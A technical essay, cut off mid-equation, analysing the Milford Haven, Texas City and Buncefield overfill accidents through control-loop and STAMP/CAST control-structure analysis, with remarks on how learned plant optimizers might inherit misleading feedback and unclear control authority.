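# Misleading feedback and unclear control authority in three process accidents: what they show about learned plant optimizers

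## Control loops, learned optimizers and control-structure analysis

Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots hold large amounts of flammable liquid in tanks, drums and distillation towers, and automatic controllers keep the level in each vessel near a target. A vessel overfills if more liquid enters than leaves and nothing stops the flow. Three such overfills, one in 1994 and two in 2005, led to explosions.

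On 24 July 1994, at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, liquid filled a distillation column and then a drum on the flare system, the pipework that takes waste gas to a burner. The drum's outlet pipe broke, and the escaping cloud exploded, injuring 26 people. The control room display had shown a closed valve as open.

On 23 March 2005, a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City flooded with hydrocarbons during a restart, even as its level reading fell. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, many of them in or near work trailers by the stack, according to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) in *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*.

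Early on 11 December 2005, a gasoline tank at the Buncefield depot, near Hemel Hempstead in England, overflowed while a pipeline was filling it. Its gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch did not work. Vapour from the gasoline spread about 250 metres in every direction before it ignited, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). According to *Buncefield Explosion Mechanism Phase 1*, a report from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the explosion injured about 40 people and killed no one, and the fires involved 23 large tanks.

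In all three cases, control room operators worked from readings that were false, stuck or missing, and it was unclear who could or should stop the inflow. Some plants have since added a learned optimizer, a model trained on plant data or in simulation that chooses the targets for the controllers below it. Such a model might leave the old flaws unchanged, amplify them or reduce them, depending on where it sits in the plant and what it measures. A plant with a single tank shows why.

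### One tank and one valve

Take a tank with a floor area of 10 square metres and a height of 5 metres. Customers draw 20 cubic metres an hour from the bottom, and a valve on the inlet pipe can pass anything from zero to 40. The level *h* follows from the two flows and the floor area *A*:

A · dh/dt = inflow − outflow

For a liquid of constant density this is a mass balance, so any difference between inflow and outflow changes the level. Each 10 cubic metres an hour of surplus inflow raises the level by a metre an hour.

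A control loop is a sensor, a controller and a valve or pump that together hold one quantity at a target. The target is the setpoint, here 2.5 metres. The controller subtracts the sensor's reading from the setpoint to get an error *e*, and the usual industrial controller uses that error twice to work out the valve opening *u*:

u = u₀ + K · e + (K/T) · ∫ e dt

The term K · e responds to the current error. The integral keeps growing as long as any error remains, so the loop does not settle slightly above or below its target when customers change their draw. Suppose K is 2 per metre and T is ten minutes. At a draw of 20, the valve is half open and the level is steady at 2.5 metres. If the draw stops suddenly, the level rises about 15 centimetres before the valve shuts.

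Now suppose the reading freezes at 2.4 metres while the valve is half open, so it no longer changes with the real level. The error stays at 0.1 metre, and the integral opens the valve by two percentage points a minute until it is fully open after 25 minutes. An alarm set at 4.5 metres never sounds because it uses the same reading. The tank overflows about an hour and a half after the freeze, even though every part except the sensor has worked as designed.

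In this invented example, the outcome depends on where the reading happened to freeze. If it had frozen slightly above the setpoint, the same arithmetic would have closed the valve and emptied the tank.

### The layers above the loop

A refinery has hundreds of loops. A computer system called a distributed control system (DCS) runs them and shows their readings and alarms to the operators. Operators can change a setpoint, or take a loop out of automatic and position its valve by hand.

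An optimizer sits between the operators and the loops. It writes setpoints but does not move valves, and it chooses those setpoints to get more product or use less energy within limits set by engineers. A conventional optimizer works from equations engineers wrote for the plant, while a learned optimizer learns a model of the plant from data or a simulator. Either kind can cause a spill even when every part is working. In the tank above, the 15-centimetre overshoot is harmless at 2.5 metres, but if an optimizer had raised the setpoint to 4.9 metres to hold more stock, the same sudden stop would send liquid over the rim in about four minutes.

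A trip is an automatic shutdown that should be independent of the ordinary control system, with its own sensor and its own way of stopping the flow. On the tank, it might be a float switch at 4.7 metres that closes a second valve.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the loop, the alarm, the operator's screen and the optimizer all depend on one level measurement, and only the trip has its own. A learned optimizer therefore adds a layer of decisions without necessarily adding new measurements. This is an inference from the usual arrangement, and a given optimizer may well use flows and temperatures that bear on the level.

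### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), on the control loop. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as enforcing constraints on how a system behaves, such as "the liquid must stay below the rim". An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a constraint. These controls include valves and software, as well as procedures, managers, regulators and the law.

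Control-structure analysis examines the people, organizations and devices that control a process, and the commands and feedback that pass between them. Diagrams in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) show commands running down the page and feedback running up, with controllers that have more authority placed higher. The diagram alone can reveal that one controller lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command, that another receives feedback but has no power to act on it, or that two can send conflicting commands to the same valve with no way to settle the conflict.

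Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), who write on safety management in nuclear power, list four necessary conditions for control: a model of the system, observability (feedback), controllability (a means of action) and a preference function (a goal). Leveson's loop includes the same four. For the tank, the goal is a level of 2.5 metres, the means of action is the inlet valve and the feedback is the level reading.

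The picture of the process is what Leveson calls the process model. According to Thomas (2018), a process model holds the current state, the ways in which the state can change and the relations that should hold among the variables. An operator carries all this in the head. The tank's controller has very little of it: the latest reading, the sum of past errors, and the constants K and T, which Leveson and Thomas regard as built-in assumptions about how the process responds. It has no term for the rim of the tank. A learned optimizer may have a far richer process model, but the model lies spread over its trained parameters, and an operator cannot look up the assumed level there as one looks up a reading. (This too is an inference, and a designer could make the model report its estimate.)

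Feedback can mislead even when every instrument works. Leveson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators commanded a valve to move and the panel confirmed the command, though the valve had not moved. The panel indicator was wired to show that power had reached the valve. The operators mistook the position the control system had commanded for the valve's actual position.

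### Four kinds of unsafe control action

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard when a controller gives it, or fails to give it, in particular circumstances. Leveson and Thomas sort these actions into four kinds. For the tank, the hazard is liquid above the rim, and two controllers can cause it.

| Kind | The loop's command to the valve | The optimizer's setpoint |
|---|---|---|
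| Withheld | The loop does not close the valve although the level is near the rim | The optimizer leaves the setpoint at 4.9 m although the draw is about to stop |
| Given when it is hazardous | The loop opens the valve further while the level is near the rim | The optimizer raises the setpoint to 4.9 m just before the draw stops |
| Mistimed | The loop closes the valve only after liquid has reached the rim | The optimizer lowers the setpoint only after liquid has reached the rim |
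| Held for the wrong length of time | With no draw, the loop stops closing the valve while a quarter of the flow still runs | The optimizer lowers the setpoint, then restores 4.9 m before the draw has stopped |

The handbook requires the circumstances in each entry to be the true state of the plant, not the controller's estimate of it. This matters a great deal for accidents with false readings. For example, "The loop opens the valve while the level is near the rim" is an unsafe control action. "The loop opens the valve because the reading has frozen" mixes the action with its cause, which belongs in the next step of the analysis.

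That next step works backwards to possible causes. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, or obey an unsafe command from another controller. Its process model may also be wrong, and the handbook gives several ways this can happen. The feedback may be false, as with the frozen gauge, or it may be correct but misread or ignored by the controller. It may arrive late or never, or the sensor may never have been installed. The handbook also singles out rules that assume earlier commands took effect, which are especially dangerous when there is no feedback from the valve.

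A hazard can also arise when the controller issues the correct command. For example, the controller commands a valve to close, but the valve sticks and the tank fills. Leveson and Thomas treat this path separately because a better controller cannot by itself free a stuck valve, though one with a flow meter might detect the fault.

### The steps of an accident analysis

Used on a design before anything has gone wrong, the method goes by the name STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis): define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, find the unsafe control actions, and explain how each could come about. Used after an accident, it is CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), to which Leveson gave a handbook of its own in 2019. The chapter on CAST in *Engineering a Safer World* takes the work in this order:

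1. Set out the events that led directly to the loss.
2. Define the system and the hazards involved.
3. Document the control structure that should have prevented them.
4. Analyse the physical process.
5. Analyse the higher levels of control, from operators to managers and regulators.
6. Examine coordination and communication among the controllers.
7. Trace how the system moved towards higher risk over time.
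8. Derive recommendations.

Leveson's own process-industry example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, which she retells in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Operators were warming reactors with ethylbenzene after a stop to replace the catalyst. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. When the liquid level in a separation vessel rose too high, a protection system worked as designed and shut the line to the flare to keep liquid out. This trapped the gas, and the reactor burst.

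One level up, the operators had raised the heat when it was already too high. They had no display of how fast the temperature was rising and no training in starting up this plant. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a startup and, like the designers, believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The operators' managers let them write their own startup instructions, which no safety specialist reviewed. Inspectors mostly checked that the right documents existed.

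At Moerdijk, the plant's engineers had configured the control system for normal running, and it gave operators little or no help during startup, when they needed it most. A learned optimizer trained mostly on data from normal running could have the same gap, but Moerdijk had no such optimizer, so the accident is not evidence for this.

### Blame, broken parts and control

Investigators have long explained accidents as chains of events. In the example that opens Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, water gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and at a certain pressure the tank may explode. Breaking any link would prevent the accident, and for a corroded tank this is a good account.

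A chain-of-events analysis does less well when nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The designers expected these signals, but nobody had included them in the software's requirements. In such cases, the chain of events tends to end at a person. *Systems Theory Based Accident Analysis for the Process Industry* criticizes the many investigators who stop once they reach a root cause, often a human operator, without asking why that person acted as they did.

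In control-structure analysis, the analyst still records the operator's command as unsafe, but then asks what the operator's process model was, what feedback had built it, and who else had the power to act. Leveson gives every controller, including managers, a responsibility, the authority that its available commands provide, and accountability through feedback. Control authority is the power and the recognized duty to change or stop a given flow, so a person who has the responsibility but not the command lacks it.

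### What the method leaves open

The handbook reports that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. Eight years later, Leveson was more cautious. She writes that very few scientific comparisons exist between STPA and HAZOP, the process industry's standard review, in which a team works through possible deviations in the plant one by one. The published comparisons often set expert HAZOP teams against STPA beginners, who did poor analyses. She presents this as a fault in the comparisons, but it also implies that the result depends heavily on the analyst.

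The comparison Leveson trusts most is of two analyses of a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertilizer plant. Two expert teams analysed the unit without knowing that it had later suffered a hydrogen fire. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a contributing cause, a valve cutoff that the plant needed during a trip. The STPA team found it with less than half as many people and less than half the time. This partly answers the worry about the effort STPA takes. But the comparison covers only one unit and one pair of teams, and it tests hazard analysis, not accident analysis. Leveson says that costs and the performance of trained analysts in the process industry still need study.

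Leveson and Thomas also call their four kinds of unsafe control action provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst may still miss unsafe actions that belong to one of the four kinds. Harel (2026) similarly objects that STPA assumes engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios during design, when in complex systems of people and machines they often cannot. The objection is stronger for a learned optimizer, whose behaviour may change each time its owners retrain it.

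Hindsight is the harder problem for accident analysis. Anyone who reads an accident report knows the tank was filling, which makes it hard to reconstruct the situation in a control room where nobody knew. Leveson devotes a section of her CAST chapter to hindsight, and asking for the operator's process model is meant to counter it. But this requires evidence of what people knew. In her analysis of Moerdijk, she could only guess at some of the managers' reasons because the investigators had not asked about them. Any analyst who works from a finished report is limited in the same way. A control structure also leaves out distance and fire spread, so it cannot explain why the Buncefield cloud exploded as violently as it did.

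### Existing analyses of the three accidents

Elliott (2016) applies this method in full to Buncefield in *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, a set of slides from the engineering consultancy DNV GL. The control structure in the slides is very close to the one-tank example. A supervisor, a valve and a level gauge form one loop, and beside it is a separate switch that should have closed the valve through a computer. Elliott locates the unsafe control actions in the supervisor and the trip system, and traces them to site organization and to how the trip's buyer, installer and supplier shared information. Elliott's 2017 article of the same title, in *Procedia Engineering*, claims insights that the official reports did not highlight. Wood's *Accident Analysis Benchmarking Exercise Workshop* records that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also had a team try CAST on Buncefield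 alongside other techniques.

According to the Joint Research Centre (2018), the Texas City team in the same exercise used a different method, MORT, which checks an accident against a tree of safety controls and barriers. In her 2026 article, Leveson lists causes of the Texas City accident, including inoperative level sensors and a control board that gave operators inaccurate information, but she does not analyze the control structure.

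The facts of all three accidents come from official investigations: the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) for Texas City; *Buncefield*, by the authority that enforces Britain's major-hazard rules, for Buncefield; and the HSE's investigation for Milford Haven. The control-structure accounts of Texas City and Milford Haven below are new readings of those investigations, while the account of Buncefield can be compared with Elliott's.

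## Milford Haven, 1994: a closed valve shown as open

The unit that failed at Milford Haven was a fluidised catalytic cracking unit (FCCU), which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into smaller molecules for fuels. Most of its feed, a heavy oil called vacuum gas oil, came from the refinery's distillation units, and some came from Gulf Oil's refinery across the waterway. Hot oils from the cracker heated other parts of the process. According to the Joint Research Centre, this saved energy but inevitably made the controls and the links between parts complex.

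After the reactor, a series of columns and drums separated the cracked products. One column, the debutaniser, boiled off butane and lighter gases at the top, while naphtha, a heavier liquid, collected at the bottom. The naphtha flowed through a control valve, FV-436, to the next column, the naphtha splitter. If FV-436 was shut and the debutaniser was full, liquid could leave only through the pressure relief valves, which led to the flare system.

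Each process unit had its own drum on the flare system to catch liquid, so that only gas reached the burner. The outlet pipe on the FCCU's drum was meant for gas.

The unit had a "critical process controller", separate from the DCS, that could automatically shut down the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor (which pressurizes gas from the cracker so that later columns can recover the useful part) and the power recovery train. It did not cover the debutaniser or the flare drum.

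### The morning by the clock

A thunderstorm passed over the refinery between 07:20 and 09:00. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and further power dips followed. Pumps and coolers tripped repeatedly, the safety valves on the crude distillation column lifted, and lightning ignited the vapour they released. Operators shut down the crude unit. The Pembroke Cracking Company ran the cracking plant, and during the morning operators also shut down all of its units except the fluid catalytic cracking unit (FCCU).

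The FCCU lost its feed and then regained it between 07:47 and 08:00, and two more power interruptions at 08:27 and 08:29 made the upset worse. As the level in the debutaniser fell, its control loop correctly closed FV-436 to keep liquid in the column. When liquid returned, the loop commanded the valve to open again. By about 09:40 the command had reached 100% and the flow meter by the valve showed liquid passing through, but the valve was still shut.

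The naphtha splitter, next in line, was empty for more than four hours. If it was still empty when the pipe broke at 13:23, it must have emptied before 09:23, at least 15 minutes before the command to FV-436 reached its limit.

Meanwhile, liquid collected in the debutaniser. The column vented to the flare system three times that morning. The wet gas compressor tripped twice, which the Joint Research Centre attributes to swings in feed and unrecognized valve problems. While the compressor was stopped, the gas it normally took also went to the flare. The liquid in the flare drum rose above its design level, and the flow of gas drove some of it into the outlet pipe.

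At a given speed, the force of a stream on a pipe bend is proportional to the stream's density. Liquid hydrocarbon is a few hundred times denser than the gas at flare pressure, so a slug of liquid moving at the speed of the gas strikes a bend a few hundred times as hard. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) reports that the outlet pipe was 75 centimetres across and that corrosion had thinned one of its elbows. The Joint Research Centre adds that the corrosion was known. At 13:23 the elbow broke and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. About 30 seconds later the cloud reached a heater about 110 metres away and exploded.

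The explosion also disabled the flare system, so the safest course was to let the fires burn while firefighters cooled the vessels nearby. The last fire went out on the evening of 26 July. The inside of the control room was damaged because its door was open, as power cuts had stopped the air conditioning. The accident happened on a Sunday, when few people were on site. The refinery took about four and a half months to recover fully, and during that time Britain lost roughly a tenth of its refining capacity.

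The Joint Research Centre lists the accident in a database of industrial accidents triggered by natural hazards. Lightning started the upset, but the pipe broke more than four hours after the storm had passed. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* names the direct cause as a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems during those hours. The long delay supports that judgement, because anyone who found the closed valve at 10:00 would still have had more than three hours to stop the feed.

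### Three readings that misled the operators

The operators had four figures directly related to the liquid's path. One was the commanded position of FV-436, which accurately showed that the control system had signalled the valve to open fully. The other three were misleading instrument readings.

The flow meter by FV-436 indicated flow through the valve while it was closed. This was the most damaging of the three misleading indications, because operators who doubted that the valve had opened would rely on the meter as independent evidence. The Three Mile Island operators had only a light that showed power had reached their valve, whereas the Milford Haven operators had what appeared to be a measurement of the liquid itself.

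The debutaniser's level reading stayed frozen at 79% while the column filled, so the column appeared fairly full but with room to spare.

The flare drum's level indicator reached the top of its range when the drum was only a third full. Above that point its reading stayed the same, whether the drum was still two-thirds empty or about to send liquid down the outlet pipe. The indicator was working, and it correctly showed that the level was at least that high, but operators had no measurement of the upper two thirds of the drum, where the danger lay.

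The debutaniser's two false readings also agreed with each other. Operators would expect to see a valve commanded fully open, a flow through it and a steady level if the column were passing on liquid as fast as it received it, so comparing these figures would not have revealed a problem. The contradiction appeared only at the next column, the splitter, which was empty although liquid was apparently flowing into it.

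HSE's investigators were sure that the flow reading was wrong, but not why. After the accident they tested 39 of the plant's control loops and found that 24, more than 60%, needed attention. That makes three misleading readings in one morning much less surprising than they would be in a well-kept plant. However, a loop can need attention without giving a false reading, and the Joint Research Centre describes the tests as covering instruments whose behaviour had contributed to the accident. If so, the 39 were not a random sample, and 60% may overstate the faults in the plant as a whole. HSE lists inadequate maintenance of plant and instruments among the failures behind the accident.

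### Why the column went on filling

Any of these readings could mislead an operator. The column could have filled even if every instrument had been accurate, because the level loops controlled the flow out of a vessel but not the flow into it.

The single tank's mass balance also holds, roughly, for the bottom of the debutaniser:

A · dh/dt = F_in − z · F_max

Here *F_in* is the flow of liquid arriving, *F_max* is the flow through the outlet valve when it is fully open, and *z* is the valve's real opening, between 0 and 1. In normal running, *z* follows the loop's command, so the loop can match the outflow to the inflow. When the valve sticks shut, *z* is zero and the equation becomes A · dh/dt = F_in. The loop's command no longer appears in the equation, so the level rises at the same rate even if the loop raises its output to 100%, as it did by 09:40.

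The frozen reading was wrong, but it did not make the loop's command any worse. If the setpoint was below 79%, a reading fixed at 79% would have kept the loop commanding more outflow, and an overfilling column needs its outlet fully open. The valve did not move in response to this correct command.

The reason for controlling the outflow is where the production rate is set. Most plants set the rate for the whole line in one place, which control engineers call the throughput manipulator. If it is at the feed, every vessel downstream has to pass on what it receives, so each level loop must act on the outlet. If it is at the product end, each vessel has to be refilled as material is drawn off, so each level loop must act on the inlet. Engineers call this the radiation rule, because the loops point away from the throughput manipulator in both directions. *Bidirectional inventory control with optimal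 use of intermediate storage* (Zotică, Forsman and Skogestad, 2022) shows that local loops that follow the rule keep the mass balance of every vessel satisfied at steady state.

The arrangement fails when a blockage appears somewhere other than the throughput manipulator. Zotică and colleagues treat such a disturbance as a drop in a valve's maximum opening, and FV-436 is the extreme case, with a maximum opening of zero. The blocked valve then limits the flow while the feed continues at its old rate, so liquid builds up between the feed and the valve.

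Liquid can build up quickly when the outflow is blocked. In the tank that Zotică and colleagues simulate, the level is 2.07 metres out of a possible 2.3, and losing half the inflow empties the tank in 4.14 minutes. From these figures, if the outflow stopped, the tank would fill in about 14 seconds from that level and in about two minutes from 0.23 metres. They advise a low setpoint wherever a loop acts on the outflow, to leave as much empty space as possible for a blockage. Their tank is small, and the debutaniser was a different size, but the calculation shows that spare volume gives operators time, though they still need to cut the feed.

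### A second level controller

The remedy is to give each vessel two level controllers, one that adjusts the outflow and has a low setpoint, and one that adjusts the inflow and has a high setpoint. In normal running the level stays near the low setpoint, and the second controller's output is set to a fully open inlet valve. A selector on that valve takes the smaller of this output and the feed rate the operator wants, so the operator's rate applies. If the outlet blocks, the level rises to the high setpoint and the second controller's output falls until it is the smaller of the two. The inflow then drops without anyone having to notice the blockage. The vessel upstream fills to its own high setpoint and its inflow is cut in the same way, and so on back to the feed.

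The engineer F. G. Shinskey proposed this scheme in 1981, thirteen years before the accident. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, applies it to a separator that receives gas and liquid from a well. If the liquid outlet valve reaches its limit, the level rises from the low setpoint to the high one and the controls then reduce the feed. Skogestad writes that with fixed loops, a new bottleneck or a temporary stop requires manual intervention, which puts a heavy burden on operators. The FCCU was in a similar position on 24 July, because once FV-436 had stuck, only a person could cut the flow into the debutaniser.

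With a working level instrument, a second controller would probably have cut the flow into the debutaniser well before the column filled. But the reading was fixed at 79%, so the controller's response would have depended on its setpoint. Zotică and colleagues put the high setpoint fairly close to the physical limit. At 90%, for example, the second controller would not have acted at all that morning. A high setpoint below 79% would have cut the feed as soon as the reading froze, and kept cutting it however little liquid the column held. The scheme therefore deals with a stuck valve, but not with a stuck valve and a frozen level reading together.

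Even with a correct reading, the correction would have had to pass back through each vessel to the cracker feed, because cutting the flow into the debutaniser only moves the surplus to the vessel before it. The published schemes were also tested in simulation, and Skogestad notes that such controls can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers when the measurements are noisy. In his separator, every constraint requires less feed, so the controllers never conflict over whether to raise or lower it. A cracker may not be so simple. In *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* (Purdum and Kerin, 2024), Kerin points out that shutting down some equipment is more dangerous than keeping it running.

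### No screen for the whole process

The control system held all the facts that would have revealed the closed valve. The operators could see that FV-436 had a fully open command and an apparent flow, and that the splitter was empty, but no display put these facts side by side. HSE found that the control panel graphics did not provide the necessary overviews of the process, and the Joint Research Centre adds that the way the screens were set up made it hard for operators to understand the cause of the upset.

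No screen showed the mass balance of the columns. An operator could work it out from separate readings, but only by suspecting the right column, finding the figures and doing the arithmetic during an upset, when alarms were arriving faster than anyone could deal with them. Judging by the lessons drawn afterwards, nothing in the operators' training would have prompted them to do this. Those lessons included training refinery staff to carry out simple volume and mass balance checks whenever they have trouble with a flow or level, and providing an overview display that summarizes those balances. Marsh would also include the heat balance.

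Purdum and Kerin, discussing the accident thirty years later, say that distributed control systems were still new to industry in 1994 and that their designers were still learning how to lay out graphics. Kerin thinks modern displays are much better, but this is a judgement about the industry, and we can't infer from it whether a given plant now shows its operators a mass balance.

Even with an overview, a balance calculated for the debutaniser alone from the false flow and the frozen level might have looked acceptable. The error would have shown only if the calculation had included the splitter.

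### The pump-out change of 1991

The flare drum was the last place where the liquid could have collected without causing harm. A flare drum always collects some liquid, which pumps remove. The original system at Milford Haven automatically pumped the liquid at a high rate to slops tanks, where the refinery kept it for reprocessing. In 1991 the plant changed the automatic system to return the liquid at a low rate to the FCCU's own recovery section. The change was meant to make the plant more efficient and benefit the environment, and Marsh describes it as an effort to lose less hydrocarbon and save on reprocessing.

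The change cut the rate of automatic removal from about 221 cubic metres an hour to between 7 and 9, at least a 24-fold reduction. If the pumps had run continuously from 09:40 until the pipe broke 3 hours and 43 minutes later, the old system could have removed about 820 cubic metres and the new one between 26 and 33.

The lower pumping rate would hardly have been noticeable in normal operation, because a small pump is enough for a drum that collects a little liquid each day. The new arrangement also recovered that liquid cheaply. The high rate was useful only during an upset, and the plant no longer had it then. The Joint Research Centre reports that no safety assessment of the modification was recorded, and HSE lists the lack of an assessment among the failures that led to the accident. A HAZOP review would have covered what happens when liquid enters the drum faster than the pumps remove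 it.

The new route also kept the liquid in the unit. The debutaniser was part of the recovery section, so liquid that passed from the column into the drum was pumped back to the section it had come from. This is an inference from the layout Marsh describes, and at such low rates the returned liquid would have added little to what was already there. But even a larger pump on the new route would not have served the purpose of the old route, which sent the liquid out of the unit.

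Without the help of software, the people who made this change improved the plant by one measure but reduced its capacity in a condition that the measure did not cover.

### The optimizer that the plant already had

In 1994 the FCCU had an optimization system called ACPOS, which HSE's investigators describe as a system for stable running. On the morning of 24 July, the unit was never stable after the storm arrived. Nothing in their description links ACPOS to the accident, so the control structure below omits it. ACPOS shows that a plant could have an optimizer for steady conditions and leave upsets to its operators long before anyone trained such a system on plant data.

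### What each controller believed

The control structure on 24 July had several controllers, each acting on a different part of the plant with its own feedback. The table includes the people whose earlier decisions determined how fast the drum could empty. The third-column entries for the managers and engineers are inferred from what they did.

| Controller | What it could change | What it took to be true | The actual state |
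|---|---|---|---|
| Debutaniser level loop | The command to FV-436 | The level was 79% and the valve would follow the command | The column was overfilling and the valve was shut |
| Control room operators | Setpoints, valve commands, the feed and the shutdown of the unit | Naphtha was leaving the debutaniser through an open valve | No naphtha was leaving, and the splitter was empty |
| Critical process controller | Automatic shutdown of the reaction system, the compressor and the power recovery train | Readings from those three areas | The danger was in the debutaniser and the flare drum |
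| Managers on site | The decision to keep the FCCU running | The unit could ride out the upset | The unit needed to be shut down |
| Engineers behind the 1991 change | The rate and route of pumping from the flare drum | The drum would receive small amounts of liquid | The drum received far more than the pumps could remove |

The operators believed that the debutaniser was passing on its liquid, which explains much of what they did. That belief gave them no reason to cut the column's feed, and would have led them to look elsewhere for the cause of the high pressure and repeated venting. Their unsafe control action was not stopping the flow into a column that could not empty. Blaming them for this would ignore that the column's two instruments agreed with each other and with the command.

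The empty splitter is harder to explain, because it was on their screens and contradicted their understanding of the plant for more than four hours. But they were also dealing with the loss of the other units, a compressor that kept tripping and a stream of alarms. In Purdum and Kerin, Kerin argues that the refinery was trying to manage an emergency and run a unit at the same time, and that these are very different jobs. Some managers had taken on hands-on tasks during the upset, so fewer people were free to stand back and ask why the splitter was dry.

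HSE's criticism of the attempts to keep the unit running concerns a different decision, whether to shut down the FCCU. That decision did not require knowing which valve had stuck, because three ventings and two compressor trips were enough evidence that the unit was not under control. The Joint Research Centre records that the operators' training had not prepared them for a long upset, and one of the lessons from the investigation was that staff need guidance on when to begin a controlled or emergency shutdown.

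The critical process controller may have added to the load on the flare. It was there to protect the compressor, so it probably carried out the two compressor trips, although this is not explicit in the sources. Each trip would have protected the compressor but sent its gas towards a drum that already held too much liquid. Neither the debutaniser nor the drum had its own trip on that controller.

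Only the debutaniser's relief valves responded to the real condition of the column, because its pressure opened them directly, without a reading from the control system. They could not reduce the feed, and they sent the surplus to the flare drum, where the pumps now removed at most 9 cubic metres an hour.

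## Texas City, 2005: a level reading that fell while the tower filled

At Texas City, an operator kept a working outlet valve shut for nearly three hours while a pump sent liquid into the tower. The level reading on his screen was falling for almost all of that time. At Milford Haven, by contrast, the outlet valve stuck shut while the control system commanded it to open.

The tower, a raffinate splitter, was part of the refinery's isomerization unit, which made higher-octane components for gasoline. It was 170 feet (52 metres) tall and 12.5 feet across. Raffinate, a liquid mixture of hydrocarbons from another unit, entered about halfway up. A furnace heated the liquid at the bottom, the lighter part rose as vapour to condensers, and the heavier part flowed from the bottom through a level control valve to storage. In automatic mode, the valve's control loop held the level by changing the outflow,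 as the loop on the debutaniser did.

The level transmitter, which sent its reading to the DCS, covered only five feet, ending nine feet above the bottom of the tower. The 161 feet above that had no level measurement. One alarm depended on the transmitter and sounded at a reading of 72%, or 7.6 feet. A separate switch should have set off a second alarm at 7.9 feet. Nothing shut off the feed automatically when the level was high.

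### The start-up by the clock

The unit had been down for a month of maintenance. At 02:15 on 23 March, a night-shift operator began filling the cold tower. The first alarm sounded at 03:09, but the second never did. He shut off the pumps when the reading was 99%, which should have meant just under nine feet. The CSB later calculated that the liquid had reached 13 feet, four feet above the top of the transmitter's span. The operator kept the outlet valve closed and left the rest of the start-up to the day shift, which learned little about what he had done.

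At 09:40 the day board operator, who ran this unit and two others from a central control room, opened the outlet valve for three minutes, then closed it. Because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, he believed he should not send heavy raffinate to storage. He also wanted plenty of liquid in the tower to protect the furnace. The feed restarted at 09:51, and by 10:10 it was running at 20,000 barrels a day, or about 130 cubic metres an hour. Operators lit two furnace burners at 09:55 and two more at 11:16.

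| Time | Reading on the screen | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13 ft |
| 11:16 | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The readings come from the control system's records, and the CSB worked out the actual levels after the accident. At 13:04 the reading was wrong by 150 feet.

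The rising liquid compressed the nitrogen left in the tower, and by 12:41 the pressure had reached 33 pounds per square inch (psi). Operators thought the bottom of the tower had overheated, as it had in earlier start-ups, so they opened a vent by hand and cut the fuel to the furnace, and the pressure fell. The board operator was now concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and at 12:42 he began to open the outlet valve in steps. Liquid began flowing out at 12:59, and five minutes later more was leaving the tower than entering it.

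### The overflow

Opening the outlet was the right action, but it came so late that it sped up the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed. According to BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), an interim report from the company's own investigators, the feed temperature rose from 126°F to 260°F between 13:01 and 13:10. Until then, cold liquid in the upper tower had condensed the vapour bubbles rising from below. As that liquid warmed, it expanded and the bubbles stopped condensing.

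At 13:04 the liquid needed to expand by less than 8% to fill the tower. At the flows recorded then, the net outflow would have lowered the level by only about two feet in the next ten minutes.

At 13:14 liquid spilled over the top into the vapour pipe, which ran down 148 feet to three relief valves. Operators saw the pressure jump to 63 psi and attributed it to trapped gas or a lack of reflux, the condensed liquid that pumps return to the top of the tower. The weight of the liquid in the pipe accounts for nearly all of the jump. BP reports a pressure of 20.5 psi just before the overflow, and a 148-foot column of cold raffinate adds about 43 psi.

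The relief valves, set to open at 40 to 42 psi, stayed open for about six minutes and released 51,900 gallons (196,500 litres) into a blowdown drum. The drum, part of the refinery's 1950s design, vented through a stack open to the air. Together, the drum and stack could hold 22,800 gallons. Some of the liquid drained to a sewer, and the rest filled the stack and shot out of the top.

The drum's high-level alarm did not sound. The board operator noticed this and went on looking for trapped gas. When a radio message reported liquid coming from the stack, he and a colleague moved to shut off the furnace fuel, but nobody stopped the feed. The fuel valve closed five seconds before the explosion at 13:20:04. The most likely source of ignition was an idling diesel pickup about 25 feet from the drum. The nearest of the trailers where people died was 121 feet from the release, according to the Chemical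 Safety Board's news release *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005).

### Why the reading fell

The transmitter was a torque-tube displacer, which measures level by the change in apparent weight of a heavy body hanging in the liquid. The upward force on the body equals the weight of the liquid it displaces, so the force depends on how much of the body is submerged and how dense the liquid is.

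Let *L* be the length of the body, *h* the height of the liquid above its lower end, *s* the specific gravity of the liquid (its density relative to water) and *s₀* the specific gravity for which a technician has calibrated the instrument. For a body of even thickness:

reading = (s/s₀) · (h/L), while h is less than L

reading = s/s₀, once the liquid covers the body

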